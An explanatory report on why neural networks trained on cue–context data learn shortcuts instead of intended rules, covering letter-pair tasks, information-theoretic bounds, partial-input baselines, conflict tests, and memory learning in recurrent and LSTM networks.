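# How the pairing of cues and contexts in training data decides whether a neural network learns a rule or a shortcut

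## How can a training set hide the need for context?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Its designers gather inputs, attach the right answer to each, and run a procedure that adjusts the network until its answers match. They nearly always intend the network to learn a particular rule for getting from input to answer, which it can then apply to new cases. But other rules may fit the examples too, so a network can get every example right without having learned the intended one. Very often, it has learned to answer from one part of the input while ignoring another part that the intended rule depends on.

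Whether a training set hides the need for context depends partly on how its designers combined the parts of each input. In many tasks the input divides into a cue, which the network is given when it has to answer, and a context, which is whatever else the intended rule requires, such as an earlier word, a picture that goes with a question, or an instruction to a robot. If each cue in the training set always appears with the same context, the context adds no information, and a network that ignores it can do just as well during training. The network makes errors later, when a familiar cue appears with a different context.

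### Training, rules and shortcuts

A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A network can have anywhere from a few dozen weights to many billions. Training usually adjusts them by gradient descent. The network takes a batch of examples and produces an answer to each, typically as a set of probabilities. A formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the right answers. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if only that weight increased slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch, thousands or millions of times. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network ends up answering correctly.

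This procedure does not include the designers' rule. In its plain form, the loss depends only on the network's answers to the training examples, so two networks that give the same answers to those examples have the same loss, even if their answers to other inputs would differ greatly.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The definition comes from sorting rules by the tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training examples. Some fit the training examples but fail on new ones from the same source, as a memorised list of answers would. The rules that pass both tests include shortcuts as well as the intended rule, and more examples from the same source cannot separate them. Separating them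 requires an out-of-distribution test, one whose inputs differ systematically from the training examples.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and the researchers acknowledge that the choice of which one counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every place in the image, could not have taken this particular shortcut. The training data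 determine which shortcuts are available, but whether a network can take one also depends on its architecture.

### How an earlier input reaches the answer

When the context comes before the cue, a network can use the context only if some information about it is still available when the network answers. The two main designs for processing sequences keep that information available in different ways.

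A recurrent network reads one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it rewrites at each step:

new state = *f*(*W* × old state + *U* × current item + *b*)

Here *W*, *U* and *b* are weights, the same at every step, and *f* is a fixed nonlinear function. Suppose the network reads the letter A and then the letter X. When X arrives, only the old state contains information about A. If A and B produce the same state, or if the difference between their states fades before the network has to answer, no later calculation can recover which letter came first.

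A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps every item of its input available at once, so the A never fades. At the position of X, its attention mechanism scores X and each earlier item, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the information from those positions. If the A's weight is close to zero, or if the information passed along is the same for A as for B, the answer will still not depend on it.

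Both designs give the network access to the context, but neither guarantees that the network will use it. The network has to learn to do so through gradient descent, which favors using the context only where that lowers the loss. This is why short letter sequences are a convenient test of whether recurrent networks keep track of earlier inputs.

### Two letters and sixteen rules

In an example task, the network sees A or B, then X or Y, and must answer yes only for A followed by X. The second letter is the cue, because it is present when the network must answer, and the first letter is the context. A yes/no rule assigns one of two answers to each of the four possible pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules.

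Now suppose the training set contains only AX (yes) and BY (no). This is one-to-one pairing, in which each cue appears with only one context. The two examples don't determine the answers for AY and BX, so four rules fit the training set perfectly.

| Rule | AX | BY | BX | AY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if A and X | yes | no | no | no |
| Yes if A | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yes if X | yes | no | yes | no |
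| Yes if A or X | yes | no | yes | yes |

The rule "X" is a partial-input shortcut because it depends only on the cue. The rule "A" is also one because it depends only on the context. The rule "A or X" is odder, since a network that had learned it would use both letters and still get half of the possible pairs wrong.

Only a training set that includes both missing pairs, BX and AY, singles out the intended rule, "A and X", from the four candidates. Adding BX with the answer no eliminates "X" and "A or X", which both give yes for BX, but leaves "A" as an alternative. Adding AY with the answer no eliminates "A" and "A or X", but leaves "X". More copies of AX and BY, even a million of each, eliminate none of the four rules. Geirhos and colleagues make the same observation about real datasets, where scaling up the data does not by itself remove the opportunities for shortcuts.

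Adding BX puts X after a new first letter and changes the correct answer, so a network has to know what came before X. This is crossed pairing, in which a cue appears with several contexts and the correct answer changes with the context. Adding AY keeps the first letter the same and changes the second, so the network has to attend to the second letter, the cue.

### What the context is worth in bits

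Real training sets seldom leave a pair out completely. More often, the awkward pairs are present but rare. Psychologists use such a mixture in the AX continuous performance test, where a participant watches pairs of letters and presses one key for A followed by X and another key for everything else. (Psychologists call the first letter the cue and the second the probe, so their "cue" is what this report calls the context.) In *A comprehensive study of cognitive control in healthy aging*, De Pue, Stuyck and colleagues (2025) gave the test to young and older adults with 70% AX pairs and 10% each of BX, AY and BY, where B stands for any letter except A and Y for any letter except X. A 100-trial version in *The impact of induced stress on reactive and proactive control in depression* has the same proportions, but *Sleep-dependent upscaled excitability, saturated neuroplasticity, and modulated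 cognition in the human brain* describes a version with 40% AX, 40% BY and 10% each of BX and AY.

A network trained on the 70/10/10/10 mixture could answer from the second letter alone, yes to X and no to Y. It would be right on every AX, AY and BY pair and wrong only on BX, so its accuracy would be 90%. Someone who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the first letter hardly matters.

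Information theory gives a better measure. The entropy of an unknown quantity, written *H*, is the average number of bits needed to settle it: zero if its value is certain, one for a fair coin. Write *R* for the right answer, *Q* for the cue and *C* for the context. *H*(*R* | *Q*) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains, on average, once the cue is known. The conditional mutual information between context and answer is the amount by which learning the context as well reduces it:

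*I*(*C*; *R* | *Q*) = *H*(*R* | *Q*) − *H*(*R* | *Q*, *C*)

In the 70/10/10/10 mixture, X appears on 80% of trials. The answer is yes on seven-eighths of those, which gives an entropy of about 0.54 bits. Y appears on the other 20%, where the answer is always no and the entropy is zero. The average is 0.8 × 0.54, or about 0.43 bits. Knowing the first letter as well removes all the remaining uncertainty, so the first letter contributes the full 0.43 bits.

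The usual training loss for such tasks, cross-entropy, is an average number of bits (up to a constant factor). Its lowest possible value is the conditional entropy of the answer given whatever information the network uses, a fact that *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) applies to robot control. A network that ignores the first letter can never get its average loss below 0.43 bits per trial, while one that uses the letter can approach zero. Conditional mutual information is therefore the amount by which using the context can lower the minimum loss.

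How large can it get? The joint uncertainty about answer and context, given the cue, can be added up in either order:

*H*(*R* | *Q*) + *H*(*C* | *Q*, *R*) = *H*(*C* | *Q*) + *H*(*R* | *Q*, *C*)

Rearranging gives

*I*(*C*; *R* | *Q*) = *H*(*C* | *Q*) − *H*(*C* | *Q*, *R*)

and since an entropy of this kind is never negative,

*I*(*C*; *R* | *Q*) ≤ *H*(*C* | *Q*)

Once the cue is known, the context can add no more information about the answer than the uncertainty that remains about the context. If the cue determines the context, no uncertainty remains, so the context adds nothing. Calculating these quantities for several training mixtures shows how they differ.

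| Training mixture | Accuracy from the cue alone | Bound: uncertainty about the context | What the context adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX and BY, half each | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| AX, AY and BY, a third each | 100% | 0.67 bits | 0 bits |
| AX 40%, BY 40%, BX 10%, AY 10% | 90% | 0.72 bits | 0.36 bits |
| AX 70%, the others 10% each | 90% | 0.63 bits | 0.43 bits |
| All four pairs, 25% each | 75% | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
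| All four pairs, 25% each, but with yes for both AX and BY | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With equal proportions, the context adds half a bit of information, and the cue alone gives 75% accuracy. A network that always answered no would also score 75%, so accuracy needs to be compared with that of the best constant answer. The context cannot add a full bit in this task because Y alone determines the answer. It does add a full bit in the last row, where the task is different and neither letter predicts the answer without the other.

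*LangForce* (2026) applies the same inequality to robot policies that ignore their instructions. Where the scene determines the instruction, the instruction adds no information about the action. The paper concludes that the model cannot learn any further dependence on the instruction, which is a stronger claim than the inequality supports. "A and X" fits the one-to-one training set exactly as well as "X" does, so a network might learn it. Zero bits means that the loss does not favor using the context, but it does not determine which of the two rules the network learns.

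### Different answers or the same answer

In the row for AX, AY and BY, the cue Y appears in two contexts, so the training set is more varied than the one-to-one set, and two-thirds of a bit of uncertainty about the context remains once the cue is known. Yet knowing the context doesn't help predict the answer. Both Y pairs have the answer no, and X never appears after B, so a network can still get every training pair right by answering yes whenever the cue is X. A designer who counted how many contexts accompany each cue would be wrongly reassured by this training set.

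A training set makes context necessary only if the right answer to the same cue changes between contexts. If the answer to X is yes after A and no after B, any network that treats the two cases alike must get one of them wrong. If the answer stays the same across contexts, the examples are evidence that context is irrelevant. Suppose all four pairs appear, and the right answer is yes when the second letter is X and no otherwise. The only one of the sixteen rules that fits is "X", which ignores the first letter, even though the training set has the greatest possible variety of contexts.

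Designers very often want a network to ignore context. Geirhos and colleagues discuss image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail to recognise them on beaches, because grass was a good predictor of "cow" in training. Adding photographs of cows on beaches, labelled "cow", would weaken that link. They also report that varying colour, size, texture and lighting in simulation helps a robot's training carry over to the real world. In each case the background changes while the correct answer stays the same, so the network should learn to ignore the background.

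The advice to "use more varied data" is therefore ambiguous. Varying part of the input makes a network more sensitive to that part if the correct answer changes with it, and less sensitive if the answer stays the same. If a team wants its network to follow instructions but responds to failures by collecting many new phrasings of the same instruction for the same scene, the network can ignore the new variation and still answer those examples correctly.

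### Removing the context: the partial-input baseline

Researchers can list every rule for inputs of two letters, but not for photographs or sentences, so there they estimate what a shortcut could achieve by training a network that can use nothing else. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the method in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from both the training and the test examples, then train a model from scratch on what remains and test it. This model is called a partial-input baseline. For the 70/10/10/10 letter mixture, a baseline without the first letter would score 90%.

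The method's best-known use is in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Adam Poliak and colleagues argued in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) that interesting inference ought to depend on both sentences. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that labelling a hypothesis by itself is not even a well-defined task. Yet on SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, Feng and colleagues got 88.28% accuracy from a model that saw both sentences and 70.10% from one that saw only the hypothesis. Guessing among the three labels would give about a third. The hypothesis-only model probably did so well because crowdworkers were given a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit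 each label, and they tended to use certain words when writing contradictions.

If a hypothesis-only baseline scores well, the dataset can be solved, to that extent, without the context. A low score does not rule out a trivial shortcut that uses the context. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by making three copies of each SNLI example, giving each copy a different label, and replacing its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis then appears with three contexts and three different answers, so the pairing is perfectly crossed and a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance. A model that also sees the premise scores 100% by reading the label from it, and learns nothing about inference.

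A premise-only baseline would detect that trick, so they built a second version in which only a combination of two code words, one in each sentence, reveals the label. Any single code word is compatible with all three labels, so no partial-input baseline can exploit the pattern. Crossed pairing is therefore not sufficient by itself, because it forces a network to use the context but not to use it in the intended way. The stars and moons are a similar case. Neither the height of a shape in the picture nor its left-right position predicted the category by itself, but the network combined the two into a shortcut.

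Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in the unmodified SNLI dataset. When they gave the hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%. That amounts to solving 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. The extra word should be nearly useless, since no person would say that "camera" contradicts "The young boy is crying", but in the training examples nearest to that example, children were smiling at cameras.

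More recently, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguished two ways to test whether a benchmark can be answered without its images. A blind test withholds the image from a finished model. The other test trains a text-only model on the benchmark's own questions and scores it on questions held out from that training. The two tests can give very different results. On MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark of questions about images, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the image, but training a smaller text-only model on the questions lowered its score by 0.7 points. GPT-4o's correct answers seem to come mostly from what it already knew. On VSI-Bench, which asks about spatial layout in videos, the same training added 17.9 points. The benchmark's questions come from templates, and their answers follow patterns.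 More than half of the counting questions, for example, have the answer "2".

Brown and colleagues then trained a video model on 10,000 further questions made with the VSI-Bench templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the higher score is weak evidence of better spatial understanding.

### Setting cue against context: the conflict test

A partial-input baseline's success does not prove that a model with access to the full input takes the shortcut. The baseline is a different network, trained under different conditions, and it had to rely on the cue because it lacked the context. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this point with a thought experiment in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A student who can't see the relevant material has to exploit quirks in the questions, but the same student may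 well do the task properly when given all the material.

Telling whether a network has learned the rule or a shortcut requires a conflict test, which uses inputs for which the two give different answers. For a network trained only on AX and BY, one such input is BX. If the network answers yes, it has learned either the shortcut "X" or the shortcut "A or X". A no is consistent with the intended rule but also with the shortcut "A", so testing AY is necessary to tell those two apart. A conflict test can distinguish only between the rules that its designer thought to compare.

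Srikanth and Rudinger built theirs from 600 examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task in which an additional sentence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. They picked examples that a partial-input model, or a crude model that looks only at which words and short phrases occur, had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain a usable pattern. Then they kept the target sentence fixed and rewrote the context so that the right label changed. For example, one hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl walks an ox through a green field, so the label is contradiction. The edited premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment.

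A model trained on the ordinary, flawed data got about 73% of the edited SNLI examples right, averaged over the six kinds of label change, and about 75% on the related task. A network that had learned to ignore the context would have kept giving the old label and failed nearly all of them. The paper's title is therefore a fair reply to people who dismissed such models outright, but it is slightly too optimistic. The same model scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, and its accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment. On a small group of examples from the related task, it stayed highly confident in the label that the edit had made wrong. These results suggest that the model used the context but was still influenced by the cue.

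The AX test works the same way on people, with its rare pairs as the conflict items. Participants who keep the A in mind and prepare to press the target key will have trouble with AY, while those who wait for the second letter and react to it will have trouble with BX. De Pue and colleagues found slower responses and more errors on AY than on BX in every age group, which suggests that all the groups relied on the first letter. The experimenter had told participants the rule beforehand, so their errors reflect a bias in applying it. A network has only the examples, so the same error may mean that it never learned the rule.

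Vision research has the most widely used conflict test and the longest list of complaints about it. In 2019 Geirhos and a group of co-workers made images with the shape of one category and the surface texture of another, a cat with an elephant's skin for instance, and found that standard image classifiers tended to name the texture where people named the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score:

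shape bias = correct shape answers ÷ (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

The shape-bias formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that named the shape in 30 images out of 1,000, the texture in 10 and neither in the other 960 would have a shape bias of 75%, despite naming the shape in only 3% of images. The same paper shows that outlines leak into the supposedly pure textures, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the textures also carry colour and that the set-up forces a choice between two features when a network may be using others.

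Even a flawless conflict test would show only which feature determines a network's output when two features disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) observes that this is different from how much ordinary recognition, where the features nearly always agree, depends on each. The network's intermediate layers may still represent the feature that did not determine the output. A network that wrongly outputs yes for BX may have detected B but given it too little weight.

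## Do recurrent networks learn the history once the task requires it?

Crossed pairing makes the context necessary, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent will learn to use it. With A and X, a recurrent network's hidden state has to carry one letter across one step. Over longer gaps, recurrent networks sometimes learn the history quickly, sometimes only after very long training, and sometimes not at all, even when they cannot answer the training examples correctly without it.

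### Predicting the next letter

*Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) gives the clearest early account of why. It studies the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman had published the year before. This network reads a string one letter at a time and, after each letter, predicts the next one using a copy of its hidden state from the previous step. The training procedure works on one step at a time and treats the copied state as a fixed input, so it never calculates how an earlier state should have differed to make a later prediction correct.

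The strings came from the Reber grammar, which the psychologist Arthur Reber had used to study how people pick up patterns. The grammar is a small map of nodes joined by one-way arrows, each labeled with one of the letters T, S, X, V and P. A random walk from the start node to the end spells out a string, such as TXS or PTVV. Every letter appears on two arrows, so the current letter alone doesn't determine which letters can come next. In TXXVV, X or S can follow the first X, while T or V can follow the second. The current letter is the cue, the earlier letters are the context, and the pairing is crossed.

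A network with only three hidden units learned this grammar from 60,000 random strings. A string counted as accepted if the network gave every letter in it an activation above 0.3 just before that letter arrived. The network accepted all of 20,000 new grammatical strings. Of 130,000 random strings, it accepted the 260 that happened to be grammatical and rejected the rest.

The network did learn the history in this case, but the Reber grammar requires a kind of history that is convenient to learn. To predict well, the network has to keep track of its position in the grammar, and that information helps with the very next prediction.

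### The current letter first, longer histories later

Even on this task, the network ignored the context at first. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on all 43 Reber strings of three to eight letters and tested it every 50 epochs (passes through the training set). For each test, they calculated the probability of each next letter given no history, the current letter alone, the last two letters, and so on up to six, and checked which set of probabilities best fitted the network's outputs.

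Before training, the overall frequency of each letter gave the best fit. At 50 and 100 epochs, the current letter alone did. The best fit then moved to two letters, then three, four and five, and each longer history generally took longer to reach. The six-letter probabilities caught up only late in the 1,000 epochs.

Reber strings contain one S that never ends the string and another that always does. In the early stage of another run, at 100 epochs, the network gave "end of string" the same activation, 0.17, after either S.

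The researchers attribute this order to what is stable during training. Early on, the weights that read the current letter are still changing, so the hidden state that any given letter produces changes from epoch to epoch. Adjustments to the weights that read the copied state therefore change direction between epochs and cancel out. The link between a letter and its possible successors stays the same throughout, so the network learns it first. Once the hidden state for each letter settles, the network can start to use the copied state as a reliable record of the previous letter. The next hidden state then holds a record of two letters.

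If training stops early, a network may answer from the cue alone even though the training set fully requires the context. It would then fail a conflict test in the same way as a network trained on one-to-one pairs.

With enough training, the network could learn quite subtle distinctions between histories. Another run used 21 strings of at most eight letters, so the network could predict better if it kept track of the string's length so far. After TSSXXV, both P and V were possible, and the trained network gave them activations of 0.54 and 0.48. After TSSSXXV, which has one extra S near the beginning, only V could fit within eight letters, and the activations changed to 0.02 for P and 0.97 for V.

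### Why the first letter has to survive every step

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues studied what happens when the history is useless for a while and then suddenly matters. They asked when a network could learn two strings that end in different letters.

Suppose a network must learn that X follows PABC and V follows TDEF. This is easy because C always precedes X and F always precedes V, so the network can predict the answer from the last letter alone. The pairing is again one-to-one, and the earlier letters add no information.

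When PSSS is followed by P and TSSS by T, the last letter before the answer is S in both strings, so only the opening letter can determine the answer. If the two strings are equally common, the opening letter adds one bit of information, the maximum for a choice between two letters.

The argument about what this requires runs backwards from the answer:

1. At the last S, the network must predict P in one string and T in the other. It computes its prediction from the hidden state, so the two hidden states must differ.
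2. It computed those hidden states from the current letter and the previous hidden state. The current letter is S in both strings, so the difference must come from the previous hidden states.
3. At the previous step the letter was S in both strings too, so the same reasoning applies there, and at every step back to the opening letter.

If the two hidden states coincide even once, later steps cannot recover the difference between them. *Spatiotemporal discrimination in attractor networks with short-term synaptic plasticity* (Ballintyn, Shlaer and Miller, 2019) describes the same kind of loss in untrained models of brain circuits, where sequences become confused when identical stimuli bring two different states to the same one.

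An untrained recurrent network already has some of the difference in hidden state that the task requires. P and T produce different hidden states, and the difference carries over from step to step, though it fades. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues repeatedly fed the same letter to networks with random weights, the hidden state settled to a fixed pattern (to two decimal places) after about three repetitions with three hidden units and about eight with 15. For short gaps, a faint trace of the opening letter remains at the last S, and training could amplify it.

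Training also tends to erase the network's trace of the opening letter. In the middle of both strings, the correct prediction is another S. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to produce the same outputs, and the researchers argue that this also makes the hidden states more alike, an effect they call "homogenizing". The trace weakens as the network gets better at predicting the shared middle, and in some runs the total error fell and then rose sharply.

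A one-step procedure gives the network no credit, in the middle of the string, for keeping a difference between hidden states that will only be useful at the end. The loss doesn't require the states to merge, though, since two different hidden states can give the same output. Extra hidden units help because they leave room for differences that don't affect the current prediction.

The three-unit networks trained on the ordinary Reber grammar sometimes failed in this way. The next letter can be S or X after an opening T, and also after an X that follows it. Some networks developed nearly identical hidden states for these two positions. An X in either position then produced nearly the same state again, so the network could not distinguish the first X from the second.

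A network with 15 hidden units learned PSSS-P and TSSS-T, but it took about 10,000 epochs on just these two strings, including a very long plateau during which the error barely moved. Further tests varied the gap (2, 4, 6 or 12 S's) and the number of hidden units (7, 15, 30 or 120). Larger networks learned faster, especially when the gap was long, but at every size the training time grew exponentially with the gap.

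### A slight difference in the middle

The paper's most surprising experiment made the history much easier to learn without changing how much it helped predict the final letter. Each string opens with T or P, continues with a string from a slightly simplified Reber grammar that is the same after either opening, and closes with the letter it opened with. This structure, called an embedded Reber grammar, resembles a sentence with a clause inserted between a subject and its verb.

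Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on 900,000 such strings and tested it on 20,000. They scored its prediction at the end of the middle section, where the next letter must be T or P, by dividing the highest output activation by the sum of all output activations. A ratio of at least 0.6 counted as a hit if the most activated letter was correct and as an error if it was not. A lower ratio counted as a miss. The network scored 75% hits, 6.3% errors and 18.7% misses, and did best when the middle section had only three or four letters. A network that ignored the opening letter would have activated T and P about equally and scored mostly misses, so this network had partly learned the history.

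The second run changed the statistics of the middle section slightly. The choice between two letters became 80/20 instead of even at one branch point after an opening T and at a different branch point after an opening P. Every middle section could still follow either opening. When tested on strings from the original, evenly balanced grammar, where the middle section gives no clue to how the string began, the network scored 100% hits.

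The change was small by the measure from the previous section. Suppose that strings reaching one of these branch points are equally likely to have opened with T or P. The next letter then splits 80/20 after one opening and 50/50 after the other, so knowing the opening adds about 0.07 bits of information about the next letter. At the end of the string, the opening letter adds a full bit in both training sets. Remembering it could therefore improve the final prediction as much in the run that reached 75% as in the run that reached 100%. In the second run, however, keeping the opening letter in the hidden state could also slightly improve predictions during the middle section.

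The paper describes only one network in each condition, which is weak evidence for such a large effect. The second training set also had shorter strings on average (5.8 letters against 6.5), and short gaps are easier. The shorter strings probably don't explain a perfect score on the longer test strings, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of string length from that of the intended change in training.

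The hidden states support the researchers' interpretation. States at the same position in the middle section were similar after T and after P, much more so than states at different positions after the same opening letter. The opening letter changed the states only slightly, so the network could reuse what it had learned about the middle section while still carrying the history through it.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues thought natural language might offer the same help. In "The dogs that chased the cat are very playful", the verb "are" depends on "dogs", several words earlier. But a pack of dogs and a single dog are likely to chase different things, so whether the subject is singular or plural also slightly changes the probabilities of the words in between.

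### How gated memory cells changed the problem

Elman's procedure never calculates how an earlier state affected a later error. Methods that do so already existed, but they ran into a different difficulty, which Sepp Hochreiter had analysed in 1991. These methods pass the error signal back one step at a time to find out how an early state should change. Along any one path, each step multiplies the signal by a connection weight and by the slope of the unit's response function. The slope of the usual S-shaped (logistic) function is never more than 0.25, so if the weight is smaller than 4 in size, the product is below 1 and the signal shrinks. If every step halves the signal, less than a thousandth remains after ten steps and practically nothing after 100. If the product is above 1, the signal explodes and training becomes unstable.

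Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, built a network, known as LSTM, around units in which this factor is exactly 1. Each such unit, called a memory cell, keeps a running total:

stored value = previous stored value + input gate × new input

cell output = output gate × stored value (after squashing it into a fixed range)

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from its input and its recent activity. The cell updates its stored value by adding new input to the previous value, which has a fixed weight of 1, so an error signal can pass back through the cell for any number of steps without shrinking. A closed input gate keeps irrelevant letters from changing the stored value, and a closed output gate keeps the stored value from affecting the rest of the network.

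This eases the conflict that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found. The cell can hold T or P through the shared middle section while the rest of the network makes identical predictions for both strings. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report that learning on the embedded Reber grammar was not fast without output gates, because storing the opening letter disturbed the easier predictions in between.

On that grammar they used 256 training strings and 256 test strings, and counted a run as successful only if the network predicted every symbol of every string correctly. LSTM succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs, depending on the settings, after an average of 8,440 to 39,740 training strings. They cite earlier work in which Elman's network never succeeded, even after 200,000 strings. That is compatible with 75% hits, since one wrong prediction in the 512 strings fails a run.

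The embedded Reber grammar is a weak test of long memory, though, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledge. Some of its strings are short, with gaps of as few as nine steps, and a network can start by learning those. In their view, a real long-gap problem has no short examples in the training set. *Learning Longer-term Dependencies via Grouped Distributor Unit* (2019) makes the same criticism and lengthens the gap by placing several Reber strings between the opening letter and its match. It also scores the letter that depends on the opening separately from the others, and the long-range dependency proves much harder to learn. Separate scoring is sensible because only one letter per string depends on the distant history, so failing to predict it would barely lower average accuracy over all letters.

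A task of nearly the same form as PSSS-P and TSSS-T provides a better comparison. Two long strings are identical except that one begins and ends with x and the other with y. With a gap of four steps, real-time recurrent learning, an older method that calculates the effects of earlier states, succeeded in up to 78% of runs. With a gap of ten steps, it never succeeded, even after five million strings. LSTM succeeded every time with a gap of 100 steps, after about 5,000 strings.

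In the hardest version, random symbols filled a gap of at least 1,000 steps, and LSTM needed 49,000 strings, compared with 30,000 for a gap of 50. This growth is much slower than the exponential increase described in 1991. It stayed slow when the number of different filler symbols rose along with the gap. With only 50 filler symbols, so that each recurred often, the 1,000-step task took 203,000 strings.

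Early in training, even an LSTM can often reduce its error without storing anything. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that it would then use its memory cells for other purposes, such as shifting the thresholds of other units by a constant amount, and that freeing those cells could take a long time. They dealt with this by starting the output gates nearly closed, or by adding the memory cell only after the error had stopped falling, as they did in the task with x and y.

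### The same answers from different memories

Neuroscientists still train recurrent networks without gates because they want models of brain circuits. They borrow their tasks from animal experiments, and many of these tasks require history. In delayed match-to-sample, for example, the network sees one stimulus, then another after a delay, and must respond only if the two match. In the non-match version, it must respond only if they differ. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) includes both among its training tasks, along with versions in which the stimuli only have to match in category. If half the trials are matches and every stimulus is equally common in both positions, the first stimulus adds a full bit of information about the correct response once the second is known, as in the letter task when the answer is yes for both AX and BY.

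Delayed-cue tasks depend even more on history, because the network receives no input when it must answer. The "cue" is the early signal, which is context in this report's terms. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks on such tasks. Each network receives a brief left or right signal and, after a delay, must produce an output on the matching channel.

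The networks that succeeded used two different mechanisms. Some developed slow points, regions where the hidden state changes so slowly that crossing them takes up the whole delay. Others developed limit cycles, closed loops that the hidden state travels around, reaching the part that produces the response when the response is due. Both mechanisms can produce the same outputs during a trial. If the network keeps running afterwards, slow-point networks settle, while limit-cycle networks go around the loop and respond again.

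Limit cycles became more common when the delays were longer or when the task added a short period after the response in which the output had to return to zero. With that added period, the networks that learned the task learned limit cycles even at short delays. Neither change affects which signal goes with which response. The learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent, also affected the mechanism. In smaller networks on a simplified task, high rates tended to produce limit cycles and low rates tended to produce slow points, and one network began with slow points and ended with a limit cycle.

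Networks can learn different memory mechanisms for the same task. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to reproduce a stimulus after a delay, and varied how heavily they penalised large weights and large activity. Penalising large weights produced a persistent state that held the stimulus throughout the delay, while penalising large activity produced a sequence of brief patterns, with little activity during the delay and a surge when the network had to respond.

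The surge involves a trade-off between activity and sensitivity to noise. Qian and Pehlevan proved that, in linear networks, total activity multiplied by sensitivity to noise is at least the square of the delay. Reducing activity therefore raises the minimum sensitivity to noise. Their nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off.

How a network stores the history matters once conditions change. Qian and Pehlevan also trained networks on a task from mouse experiments, in which a "go" signal follows the delay, and tested them with the signal late or missing. Only networks trained with noise kept a stable record of the choice through the longer wait. A perfect score at the trained delay is therefore poor evidence that the memory will last any longer. During training, the networks needed the history at one moment, and several ways of storing it worked equally well.

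### What a longer delay does to training

Why do networks without gates find delays so hard? Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, reduced the problem to a single changing quantity *x* and a single trainable number *r*. The quantity starts at zero and changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*² + *r*

When *r* is small and positive, *x* stays near zero and then rises sharply after a time of π/(2√*r*). The task is to keep the output off for a time *T* and then switch it on for another *T*, which requires *r* = π²/(4*T*²). For a delay of 100 time units, *r* is about 0.00025.

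The loss in this model is how long the output is wrong. When *r* is far too large, the output switches on almost at once and small changes in *r* make little difference, so the loss is nearly flat. The loss falls abruptly as *r* gets close to the right value. If *r* drops below a quarter of that value, the output never switches on during the trial. Small changes in *r* then have no effect, so the gradient is zero, and a network that steps too far gets stuck giving the wrong output.

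Avoiding the trap requires a smaller learning rate for longer delays. When the loss is averaged over the trial, the largest safe rate is proportional to 1/*T*⁴, so doubling the delay cuts it to a sixteenth. The model includes only the delay, not the choice between left and right, but Dinc and colleagues found the same plateaus and sudden drops in full networks trained on standard working-memory tasks. Making the output less confident or making more dimensions of the recurrent weights trainable made learning more stable.

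Kurtkaya and colleagues measured the corresponding limit in their large set of networks. The highest workable learning rate fell roughly as the delay to the power 2.4, or by a factor of about five each time the delay doubled. When the task included the extra period after the response, the power was about 1.6, and each doubling lowered the rate by a factor of about three. As with the lopsided middle sections of 1991, an added demand on the network made the history easier to learn.

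Changing the task so that the network no longer had to hold anything in memory almost eliminated the dependence on trial length. In the delayed version, the early signal provides one bit of information whether the wait is short or long, because nothing else distinguishes left from right. So the history can be hard to learn even when the training set makes it necessary.

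## Why does training settle on a shortcut when the rule fits equally well?

Four rules fit a training set of AX and BY perfectly, with the same loss. Training still ends with one set of weights, so something besides the loss must determine which rule the network learns. Training may be biased toward simple functions, or the network may rely on whichever features are easiest to extract. A shortcut, once learned, may also leave too little error for the network to learn anything else. These explanations overlap, but they have different implications for whether more training or more data would help.

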